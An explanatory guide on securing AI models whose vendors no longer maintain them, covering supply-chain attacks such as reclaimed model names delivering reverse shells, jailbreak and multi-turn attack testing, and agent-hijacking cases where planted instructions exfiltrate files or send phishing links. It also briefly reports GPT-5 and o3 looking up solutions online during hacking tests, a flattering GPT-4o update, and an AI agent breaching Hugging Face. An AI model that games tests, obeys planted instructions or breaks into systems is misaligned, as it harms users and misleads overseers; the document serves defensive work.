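# Keeping AI models safe after their vendor stops maintaining them

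## How AI models lose their maintainers and what stops when they do

Once trained, an AI model that writes text, transcribes speech or draws pictures is a set of large files. The files consist mostly of weights (also called parameters), usually billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. Some developers keep these files to themselves and sell access to the model. Others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run whatever its developer does later.

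A deployer is an organisation that runs a model in its own product or work, as distinct from the developer that trained it. Besides the model files, deployers usually rely on developers for news of faults, better versions and safety tools that work with the model. When that support stops and the deployer keeps using the model, the model is unmaintained, or orphaned. Nobody issues fixes, retrains the weights or answers reports of faults. At first the change isn't visible, because a customer-service bot that runs on an orphaned model behaves the same the day after the developer stops maintaining it as it did the day before.

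### Retired services and orphaned files

Many deployers never hold the model's files. They pay to use the model over the internet through a provider's API (application programming interface). A hosted model is deprecated once the provider announces an end date, and retired once the service stops responding. GitHub (2026) announced on 1 July that it would close GitHub Models, its catalogue of AI models for programmers, and on 30 July it shut the catalogue and its API to all customers, including those still using them. Customers can't keep a retired hosted model safe because nobody outside the provider can run it, so they can only replace it.

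The two situations overlap when a provider hosts a model whose weights are public. In *Cortex model deprecations for June 2026*, the data company Snowflake set 10 July as the end date for several versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and warned that calls that still named them would fail. A customer who depended on one of the standard versions could move to another host, or download the weights and run them in-house. Running them in-house would make the customer responsible for looking after the model.

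AI models lose their maintainers in several ways. For example, a developer may drop a whole line of models in favour of something newer. Llama, which the next part covers, is the case most deployers will have in mind.

A model can lose its maintainer whether an individual or a company released it. OrangeMix, a generator of anime pictures, is the work of one developer, who goes by WarriorMama777, and its upkeep depends on that person's continued interest. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) ranks it among the models with the most sustained discussion on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The same ranking, which covers activity up to December 2024, includes the voice-cloning model XTTS-v2, even though the start-up behind it, Coqui, announced in January 2024 that it was shutting down. It also includes Miqu 1 70B, a leaked model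 from the French company Mistral that an individual uploaded and that never had a maintainer.

Sometimes a publisher withdraws a model but copies stay in circulation. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down almost immediately, saying it had missed a toxicity test that Microsoft requires before release. People had already downloaded the weights, and they uploaded them again elsewhere. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face repositories, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that a lot of hobbyist and commercial software depended on. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's repository failed until someone pointed them to another copy. Runway's deletion left deployers without a trustworthy source for the files, and it created a security risk because a stranger can take over a deleted account name.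 Microsoft's withdrawal also matters for model safety, since anyone with a copy of WizardLM-2 has a model that was released without a test its own makers considered necessary.

Developers cannot reliably recall an open-weight model after releasing it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

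The last way to lose a maintainer involves models that deployers have fine-tuned themselves. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it learns, say, a company's products or a hospital's way of writing notes. The company that does this controls only that last, small part of the training. If the developer stops maintaining the base model, the fine-tuned version keeps the base model's faults. The fine-tuning also doesn't carry over automatically to a successor, because it consists of changes to one particular model's weights. This happened with Llama 3.1 70B. By August 2026 Meta had removed it from its download process, and *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes Llama 3.3 70B as a "high-performance replacement". That advice is fine for a new user, but a company that fine-tuned 3.1 has to repeat both the training and the testing on 3.3.

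### Meta and the Llama models

Meta's actions in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a model still has a maintainer. That April, the company announced its new flagship model in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and offered outside access only to selected partners, through a private API preview. Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, although Meta said it hoped to open later versions. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the launch as a pivot away from open weights.

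The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026) that Meta would close the Llama API, its own hosted service, on 6 July. The API had never left public preview. Requests would return a shutdown notice, and Meta advised customers to move to other companies that host Llama. The weights stayed available for download. Three days later, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which Willison (2026) identified in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* as the first Spark model with an API.

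Meta then returned to open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a personal computer. ABC News reported that its licence is "permissive" in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). It was Meta's first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta also offers Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters. Meta therefore still releases open weights, but it has put its effort into a different model family.

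Meta still distributes Llama. In August 2026 the company's *Get started with Llama* offered Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and the safety filter Llama Guard 4 for download, and in September its developer site, under the heading *Your next build starts with Muse*, listed Llama 4 and Llama 3 beside the newer models. A deployer would most like to know when security support ends, which is the date after which a product gets no more security fixes even if it still works. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, looked for something close to this. It gave Meta no point for its versioning protocol because the company had explained how it names new versions but not how it deprecates old ones.

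Meta's model card for Llama 4, dated 5 April 2025, describes a "static model trained on an offline dataset" and says that Meta may release future tuned versions. Its guide to *Versioning, updates and migration* likewise treats an improvement as a new version to which users migrate. Under this approach, nobody repairs the weights a deployer already has, even while Meta is still actively developing the line. To get a fix, the deployer has to move to the next release. The newest Llama on Meta's site in September 2026 was still Llama 4.

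Meta has therefore not abandoned Llama, but it has not promised full support either. The models are available and documented, and Meta accepts reports of faults, but it has released no successor since April 2025 and has not published a date for one. A cautious deployer would plan as though no further Llama weights were coming.

### How often published models change

Llama is well maintained by the standards of Hugging Face. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) covers the history of more than 380,000 models up to November 2023. Each model sits in a repository that records every change as a commit. The median model had three commits, and 71 per cent had fewer than five. The mean was about seven, but the researchers traced the largest counts to automatic uploads, such as scripts that save the model file after every step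 of training. The median interval between commits was 27 minutes and the mean was 52.6 days, so most commits were probably made in the same sitting as the model's first upload.

The team also used a language model to sort 2.76 million commits by purpose. It labelled 89.3 per cent as perfective, meaning improvements and tidying, and only 2.46 per cent as purely corrective. Even that small share overstates the amount of serious repair work, since one of the paper's examples of a corrective commit is fixing a typing error. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to divide the models into two groups by activity, and 83.5 per cent fell into the low-maintenance group. Because the researchers chose in advance to have two groups, "low" only means less active than the other group and doesn't show whether maintenance was adequate.

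More recently, Choksi and colleagues gathered 1.12 million Hugging Face models and their discussions up to December 2024. Only 8.5 per cent of the models had any comment or pull request (a change that a user proposes to the owner). Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average, with fewer than two participants. The models with the most contributors showed the steepest declines because people moved on to the next release, whereas a large following tends to keep ordinary open-source projects alive.

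These counts measure conversation, so a silent repository could still be receiving new weights. Choksi and colleagues think this unlikely, and describe models as static outputs that their makers rarely update. They argue that a developer gains more from using computing power to build a new and better model than to improve an old one. Outside volunteers can't fill the gap as they do in software, because weights have no faulty line of code to find and correct, so most volunteer contributions go to the documentation. One exception was Geneformer, a model for gene-expression data, where contributors made substantive technical changes and the maintainer replied to users' requests for code and data. With most other models, a deployer should assume from the first day that no one will ever update them.

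### What a maintainer supplies

A maintainer's most valuable work is retraining the model against misuse. According to Meta's account of Llama 4, reproduced in the Stanford report, the company combined examples written by people with synthetic ones, used other language models to pick out the good ones, and included both borderline requests and adversarial ones, which are written to trick the model. A developer that still maintains its model can repeat this training when people invent new attacks. A deployer without the developer's data, staff and hardware usually cannot, and the data are seldom available. Choksi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that only 14 per cent of models on Hugging Face explicitly declare their training datasets.

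Maintainers also publish filters, or guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs, outputs, or both. Microsoft's catalogue entry for *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* repeats Meta's advice that developers deploy Llama with Llama Guard to screen for harmful content, Prompt Guard for attempts to manipulate the model, and Code Shield for insecure code. These tools become outdated, as the models they protect do, and Meta has replaced them over time. Llama Guard 4 replaced two separate filters, one for text and one for images, and covers 14 categories of hazard, from violent crime to the abuse of code tools.

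Meta pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities through its bug bounty, and asks them to allow a reasonable time for a fix before they publish. That arrangement no longer works once a vendor stops maintaining a model. A researcher who finds a way round the safeguards has nobody to tell in private, and if she publishes, deployers learn of the problem at the same time as attackers. Outsiders sometimes provide some support. Choksi and colleagues counted the comments on Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and found that a single Hugging Face employee had written 29 per cent of them, mostly to answer technical questions. But that employee could not retrain Whisper.

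The last item is less visible. A model's weights need a runtime, the software that loads the model and serves its answers. Widely used runtimes include Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama. Someone has to keep each model working properly as these programs change. Meta has done some of this work for Llama by providing reference code, tools for compressing the weights to fit smaller hardware, and instructions when it moved its code to new repositories. After a maintainer leaves, the job falls to the runtime's developers, for as long as enough people use the model to justify the work.

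### Why the same weights become less safe

An AI model can become less safe without changing, because people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safety training. That training teaches the model to refuse the kinds of request its developers thought of, in the forms they knew. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites tests of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 as evidence that jailbreak techniques evolve fast enough to keep pace with the safeguards of the most recent models. An orphaned model's safeguards do not improve, and attackers can download the same weights and try as many prompts as they like unobserved. A jailbreak that works will keep working for as long as the model is in use, unless the deployer blocks it from outside the model.

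An old model's abilities also stop improving, so a successful attacker can only get it to do what it could always do, and people who want dangerous help will increasingly prefer newer open models. This is a decent reason to worry less about the danger orphaned models pose to the world at large. It does little to reduce the risk to a deployer whose old model can read customer records or send emails, because the attacker wants the deployer's data, which is no less valuable when the model is old.

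The way a model is used also changes. Castaño and colleagues describe concept drift, in which a model loses accuracy as the data it receives comes to differ from its training data. A model that screens messages for fraud will miss schemes invented after its training. Deployers also connect old models to databases, let them take actions where before they only answered questions, or fine-tune them again. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users with no bad intentions weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. The developer of a maintained model might hear of such a failure from one customer and warn the others, but each deployer of an orphaned model has to discover it independently.

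Deployers face a risk whether or not they update the runtime, the software that runs the model. An update may change how the runtime formats prompts or compresses the weights, and so may change the model's behaviour in ways nobody has tested. If the deployer freezes the runtime instead, every security hole that researchers later find in it stays open. Castaño and colleagues describe an earlier scan of the code linked to 110,000 Hugging Face models, which found many vulnerabilities. The vast majority were minor, but serious ones made up a larger share of those in popular basic packages, including Transformers.

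How much the loss of maintenance matters depends on how the model is used. An attacker has few ways to exploit a model that sorts a company's own invoices into folders and never reads text from outside. The same model is more exposed behind a public chat window, where anyone can send it text.

### Terms for the safeguards and their measurement

When nobody can fix a faulty system, security engineers put a safeguard around it, which they call a compensating control. For an AI model, this could be a filter or a limit on what the model may access. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off a filter that sits outside the model. This is a serious weakness against a criminal with a downloaded copy, but it matters much less to a deployer who runs the model on its own servers, where the public can send messages but has no access to the weights.

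Probes and safety patches are two other tools. A probe is a small classifier that detects harmful use or output from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A safety patch is a small change to the weights, activations or prompt that corrects one behaviour without full retraining.

Any detector makes two kinds of mistake, so measuring its quality takes at least two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and its filter flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. The true positive rate is 80 per cent and the false positive rate is 5 per cent.

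Researchers often publish a single figure instead, the F1 score. It combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Here the filter flagged 125 messages and was right about 80, so its precision is 64 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × (precision × true positive rate) / (precision + true positive rate)

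With 64 and 80 this gives about 71 on a scale of 0 to 100.

F1 can mislead because it depends on how common harmful messages are. If the same filter receives 10,000 messages, again with 100 harmful ones, it still catches 80 of those and still blocks 5 per cent of the harmless messages, but that is now 495 of 9,900. Precision drops to about 14 per cent and F1 to about 24, though the filter has not changed. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful material than a real service sees. A deployer who reads a good F1 score in a paper should look for the false positive rate and multiply it by the number of harmless messages that arrive in a day.

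## Securing the model files and the software that runs them

A deployer has to know which files it is running before it considers what an unmaintained model might write. Someone else may have replaced the files since the developer stopped maintaining the model. The files may contain code that runs as soon as a program opens them, and the software that opens them may have vulnerabilities that attackers already know about. These are ordinary computer security problems, and a deployer can deal with most of them without retraining the model.

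### Finding the models

The first step is to list every model in use. Hugging Face gives each model a two-part name, Author/ModelName, that programs use to download it, so the search can start with the organisation's own code. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, advise companies to review these names as they would any other software dependency. They found model names in places that a quick search would miss, such as example notebooks, documentation and default settings. Defaults matter because a program that lets users choose a model loads the default when they don't choose one.

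Finding a model's name doesn't always reveal where the program loads the model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced how real projects pass model names through their code. Some programs give the name directly to a loading function. Others store it in a variable, pass it through a custom function, or turn it into a file path, so the original name no longer appears where the model is loaded. A model can also be inside a container image, a ready-made software package that a company may have downloaded whole. It is therefore worth also searching disks and images for large weight files, and recording which base model each fine-tuned model came from.

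The list shows what the organisation runs but not whether any of it is safe. At this stage, it is mainly useful for finding programs that still download a model from the internet each time they start, because those are the ones an outsider can reach.

### When a name changes hands

A model's full name on Hugging Face includes the name of the account that owns it. Saraf and Balassiano found that when an owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then create a repository under the old model's name and put any files in it. A program that downloads the model by name alone will get those files.

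If a model's original owner deletes their Hugging Face account, requests for the model fail with a 404 error, so people at least learn that something has changed. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, perhaps after a company takeover, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and every program keeps working. When the owner then deletes the old account, the redirect lasts only until somebody registers the old name, after which the newcomer's repository takes precedence. The deployer sees no outage at any point, so for a system that nobody watches closely, a transfer followed by a deletion is more dangerous than a deletion alone.

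Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that both offered models from Hugging Face whose authors had left the site. They registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded models containing a reverse shell, code that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and runs the commands it receives. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them on both services. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register.

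Saraf and Balassiano reported this to Google in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose author has disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which stops customers from deploying them through Vertex AI. The scans don't protect companies that download models directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano describe no similar change at Microsoft, and they also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, which Google owns.

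Hugging Face does not appear to have changed the rule. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists five changes between 28 May and 30 June, none of which concerns the names of deleted accounts. An older guide, *Repository Settings*, explains who may transfer a repository to whom but not what happens to the old name. This is weak evidence, because a site can change such a rule without announcing it, but a deployer should assume that strangers can still claim old names.

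Names can also change hands legitimately. The Debian Linux project found that an account under its name already existed on Hugging Face, which gave the project the organisation name "debian" in May 2025 (Kastner, 2025, *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*). GitHub is stricter in one of its services for businesses. Once a company uses a public "action" (a reusable script for automated jobs), GitHub retires the action's name within that company's space so that nobody can create a lookalike.

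### Copies, commits, hashes and signatures

To avoid relying on the name, deployers can scan the repository, copy all of it to storage they control, and load the model only from there, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend. The copy protects against both deletion and replacement. If the original is already gone, an engineer's computer may still have a copy, because the standard download library keeps a local cache with explicit versions, as Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* describes.

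A private copy also reduces dependence on the host's security. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. A deployer that had recorded its own hashes could check its models for tampering without relying on Hugging Face's findings.

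The next step is to pin the exact version of the model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists failure to do this among the common faults in programs that use language models. A request for a model by its general name usually returns the latest version, so the model's behaviour can change even when the deployer's code does not. On Hugging Face, the deployer can instead request a particular commit, whose identifier Git calculates from the contents of the repository. If a stranger takes over the name, the program will either load the original files or fail because the new repository lacks that commit, but it will not load a different model.

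Some models come with their own Python code, which can download more files without specifying which version to use. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) ran the security checker Bandit on such code and found 3,803 instances of unsafe downloads from Hugging Face. A deployer can look for these downloads by starting the model on a machine with no internet connection and seeing what fails.

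A hash provides a separate check on the files. It is a short string that an algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from a file's contents, and changing a single byte produces a completely different string. The deployer should record a hash for every file in the repository, including the configuration and any code, and check the files against those hashes each time the model starts. The deployer should store the hashes away from the files, since an intruder who can replace the files could also replace hashes stored beside them.

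A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, but the file may already have been unsafe. If a company computes its first hashes from a tampered copy, that copy will pass every later check. When a model's publisher has disappeared, the best available test is to compare the file's hash with those of copies that other people downloaded before the publisher left. A match suggests that the file is the one the developer released, though that release may itself have been unsafe.

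A digital signature also identifies the holder of the signing key. The Open Source Security Foundation published version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025, but older model releases rarely have a signature. A signature proves that the key holder approved exactly these files, but not that the key holder was competent or honest. If a thief obtains the key after the developer has closed down, there may be nobody left to revoke it.

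### How 5,040 projects used flagged models

Few developers seem to take these precautions. Nguyen and colleagues started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Insights DB, a database run by the security company Protect AI, had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. Most of the study concerns files that can run code when a program loads them. The team searched GitHub for each model's exact name and found 21,313 references to 3,757 of the models (22.1 per cent) across 5,040 repositories.

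Some of these are harmless. The most referenced model, with 976 references, is a Hugging Face test file that developers mainly use in automated checks. Apart from test files like this, the most referenced model is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier with 594 references in 449 repositories. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. They had also used it in 82 web applications on Hugging Face. A fault in one published file can therefore affect deployers who have never heard of it.

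The researchers studied how developers load flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They converted each file into a graph of how data and decisions flow through the program, then used an algorithm to extract the structures that recur most often around a flagged model's name. Merging near-duplicates left 195 patterns. None contained a hash check, a provenance check or any step to make the model safe. Any tests before loading were used to choose a model or to see whether a copy was already on disk.

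Because the algorithm looks for frequent structures, it could have missed a check that only a few projects perform, but the result is still good evidence that checking is rare. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the loading calls in five frameworks with the flaw reported for each model, and counted 553 calls that would expose the program to that flaw. Of these, 533 loaded a saved file unsafely, 272 by using functions with no safeguard and 261 by leaving out or switching off an available safeguard.

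The researchers caution that not every such use is exploitable. Whether one is also depends on the software version. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used framework for running neural networks, has by default restricted what a file can do. A line of code that is safe on a new installation can therefore be dangerous on the older one that an orphaned model needs.

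### File formats and loading tools

Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an attacker can add instructions that run any command on the computer when the file is opened. Newer formats such as SafeTensors, which stores only the weights, contain no such instructions.

A deployer should convert its pickle files to SafeTensors where the model allows it. Conversion requires opening the old file once, so it should be done on a disposable machine with no network connection and no stored passwords. Afterwards, the deployer should compute new hashes and check that the converted model gives the same answers as the original. Conversion removes any code hidden in the file but keeps the weights exactly as they were, including any backdoor trained into them.

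It also leaves the model's separate Python code unchanged. Siddiq and colleagues found that 36,697 of the 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74 per cent, include custom loading code. Transformers, the usual library for loading these models, runs such code only if the programmer sets an option named trust_remote_code, and the code then has the same permissions as any other program the user starts. The researchers tried four scanning tools on the repositories, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading, because the tools mainly inspect model files. Someone therefore has to read the code, which is feasible for one orphaned model. One careful reading is enough because the code will never change again.

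Formats that store a model's structure as well as its weights are harder to make safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two tools that advertised safe loading, Keras (a framework for building neural networks) and Skops (a library for saving simpler statistical models). Both store the structure as JSON, a plain text format that can't run anything by itself, but the loading program builds Python objects from that text. The team found six previously unknown flaws that let a crafted model run an attacker's code.

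One of the Keras flaws is especially relevant to old models. Keras has an option named safe_mode that blocks dangerous content, but even when a user turned it on, Keras ignored it without warning for files in the older HDF5 format. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe_mode as a security boundary, and summed up the difficulty as "models are code". The Keras developers later extended the protection to HDF5.

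Labels like safe_mode affect how people behave. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners two almost identical pieces of Keras code and asked how comfortable they would feel running each. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe_mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the share who worried about hidden code fell from 83 to 15 per cent. The sample is small, but the results suggest that many people would load an unfamiliar old model because of the option's name.

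### What scanners miss

Most model scanners search a file for functions on a list of dangerous ones, without running the file. An attacker can get past them by using a function that isn't on the list or by packing the file in a way the scanner can't read. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a scanner that loads and runs the model, records the model's requests to the operating system, and raises an alarm if those requests amount to an attack, such as reading a password file and then sending data out.

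The pair tested ModelShield and six existing tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. The table below includes four of those six tools. They also ran ModelShield on 145,000 recent uploads to three public sites, where it found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One contained a reverse shell, and people had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before it was detected.

| Scanner | Malicious test files caught (of 84) | Harmless test files flagged (of 252) | Share caught of the 41 found on Hugging Face |
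|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | all, since it supplied the list |

The last column overstates ModelShield's performance, because nobody knows how many malicious models all five tools missed. It is more informative about the other tools. ModelScan caught 89 per cent of the test files but only 29 per cent of the malicious models in circulation, so a good score on a published collection is weak evidence that a scanner will catch new malicious models.

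ModelAudit's 93 per cent comes with false alarms on 36 per cent of harmless files. A company with 50 old models, all of them harmless, could expect about 18 false alarms. That rate would be unworkable for a site that receives thousands of uploads a day, but one person could work through 18 reports in a week or so. A deployer with a short list of models can therefore use a stricter scanner than Hugging Face can.

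ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. In 23 of these, the code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message, and most of the rest failed to run properly on the test machine. Hidden code that activates only on a particular input could be missed in the same way. It therefore makes sense to scan the file without opening it first, and then run it in isolation while recording what it does.

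Scan results also go out of date. After the first Keras flaw that Digregorio and colleagues found became public, Protect AI added a definition that detects it, so a file that passed an earlier scan may now fail. A clean result also means little if the scanner can't read the format. Hugging Face labelled two of the team's Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported Skops files.

### Old libraries and dropped architectures

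Even when its files are clean, an orphaned model can keep its deployer on old versions of the software that runs it. Keras 3.9 fixed the first of the six flaws, and Keras 3.11.3 fixed the HDF5 problem. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads after the release of 3.9 and found that versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones. They don't present this as proof of how many people run old versions, and automated systems that download the same package repeatedly probably inflate the counts. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if models only work with the software of their day.

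PyTorch had a similar problem in versions up to 2.5.1, where a crafted file could run code even when the programmer had switched on the restricted loading mode. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, but that mode still doesn't protect deployers whose models need an older version.

Upgrading the software brings security fixes, but a new version may no longer support the model. The maintainers of Transformers deprecated Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, because its loading code relied on pickle. They advised users who had trouble running it to reinstall version 4.35 of the library, which lacks all later security fixes. In August 2023, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, adopted a new file format called GGUF, and new versions stopped reading the old files. Owners could convert their files, but unconverted models still needed an old version of the program.

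Programs that serve a model over a network have security flaws of their own. In 2024 the security company Wiz found one in Ollama, a tool for running models locally, that let an attacker who could reach the server write files to it and take it over. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34. Versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 of vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, had a flaw in an optional component that passes data between servers. The component accepted pickled data from an open network connection, so a company using it could still have been attacked through pickle even after converting all its model files to SafeTensors.

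### Servers that anyone can reach

Flaws of this kind are most dangerous when the server is open to the internet. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, which is reasonable on a personal laptop but not on a public address. In September 2025 Cisco's Talos security team found more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, about a fifth of which had models that anyone could query. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

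The two figures differ so much mainly because of method. Talos ran a brief search, while the larger count comes from almost ten months of repeated scanning and includes machines that appeared only briefly. Neither figure measures how many of the servers ran unmaintained models. A deployer can check whether its own servers are exposed by trying to reach them from outside the company's network, which takes a few minutes.

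### Porting, backporting or isolating

A deployer whose model depends on vulnerable software can move the model to newer software (porting), add the security fix to the old software (backporting), or leave the old software unchanged and restrict what can reach it (isolation).

Porting the model to a current runtime is the most lasting of these options, since the model then benefits from fixes that other people write. It is easy when the current runtime still supports the architecture. Otherwise, an engineer has to rewrite the model's code for the new version or convert the model to another format, such as ONNX. ONNX permits only a limited set of operations, which gives an attacker fewer options, but many models won't convert to it. As with any runtime update, the model's behaviour may change, so the deployer has to run the same inputs through both versions and compare the outputs.

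Backporting changes less of the software, because it replaces only the few lines that contained the flaw. But the deployer then has to maintain a private version of the library and follow every new security notice. In Keras, for example, Digregorio and colleagues found a way round the developers' fix for the first flaw, and the developers had to add further checks. A deployer who had backported only the first fix would have remained exposed.

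A deployer can usually isolate the model server within a day, although isolation doesn't fix any flaws in the software. An isolated server runs under an account with few permissions, accepts requests only from the deployer's own application, and can't open connections to the internet. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the reverse shells in Saraf and Balassiano's tests, which worked by connecting back to the attackers. Permissions also mattered in these tests. On Vertex AI, Saraf and Balassiano reached a dedicated container with limited scope, but on Azure they obtained the endpoint's own permissions, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment.

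Isolation should come first because it also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. Porting is usually worth the effort if the model will stay in use for more than a few months, and backporting is best kept for models that can't be ported. Upgrades need the same care as model files. Nguyen and colleagues note that attackers have slipped cryptocurrency-mining malware into Ultralytics, the package that runs the YOLO family of image-recognition models. A deployer should therefore fix the version and hash of every package in the runtime, and install a new version only after testing it on a machine where it can do no harm.

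## Testing for faults that no vendor will fix

A model with clean files and a secure runtime can still leak a customer's details or quote a law that has since changed. The deployer should look for such faults before choosing safeguards, because a filter for hate speech won't help much if the model's worst weakness is following instructions hidden in emails.

The tests should run on the model with the deployer's usual prompt and settings but no filters. When a filter blocks a request, testers can't see how the model would have answered, so any fault stays hidden until someone gets past the filter.

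### Choosing the test cases

A housing association might run its chatbot on a model that the vendor no longer maintains. The chatbot answers tenants' questions, reads letters they upload, and can open or cancel repair requests. Before writing any tests, the staff should list who the chatbot could harm and how. It might give a tenant the wrong deadline for appealing against an eviction, reveal a neighbour's rent arrears, or cancel a repair because of an instruction hidden in an uploaded letter. Help with chemical weapons, which many public safety tests cover, belongs near the bottom of the list because anyone who wants that help from this model can download the same weights.

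Real traffic is the best source of ordinary cases. A random sample of past messages, with names removed, will contain misspellings, two questions asked at once, and switches between languages that test writers rarely think to include. Complaints are worth adding too, since each one describes something that has already gone wrong.

The deployer can test the model with jailbreaks published for it and its relatives. The research organisation FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, worked unchanged on the new one (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). Attacks on unrelated models are also worth trying, since 15 to 50 per cent of attacks carry over from one model to another, according to Zou (2025) in *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

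The set also needs harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a tenant asking which poison kills rats. Otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

Testing with single messages isn't enough, because many jailbreaks work gradually. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) used a multi-turn test that a deployer could copy. For each of ten harmful tasks, GPT-4o acted as the attacker. It opened with an innocent related question and then escalated, building on the target's answers, for up to eight turns. An attack counted as successful if any answer in the conversation served the harmful request. *TRACE* (2026) applied the same rule to seven kinds of multi-turn attack and about 4,000 test items. The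 rule is strict, but it makes sense because a user who gets dangerous instructions in the fourth answer still has them if the model refuses in the fifth.

Results depend heavily on which conversations the testers use. On a single attempt, the multi-turn attacks in *MultiBreak* (2026) raised the success rate against a DeepSeek model by more than 50 per cent over the strongest earlier collection. With ten attempts, they succeeded against each of the five models tested at least 78 per cent of the time. A model may therefore score well on one public collection only because the attacks in it are weak.

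If the model can use tools, the deployer should also test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the model reads during a task. AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich, pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one planted in the data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) added more serious cases, described in its January 2025 *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In these, the planted instructions were to run a program from an untrusted address, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The housing association could run similar tests on a copy of its repairs system filled with invented tenants.

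### Running the tests and grading the answers

A mistake in the set-up can look like a fault in the model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it ran the weights on its own servers, in the same compressed form that Z.ai seems to use for its customers. It first checked the installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that leaving out Z.ai's recommended prompt lowered scores on the mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent. A deployer should test the compressed version, prompt and settings that it uses, and try to match at least one published score if there is one.

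The test machine should have no internet access, so that the model can't look up solutions. In a set of hacking exercises, CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 used a solution it found online and one in which o3, another OpenAI model, did. CAISI found these by reading the transcripts and could not have found them from the scores alone.

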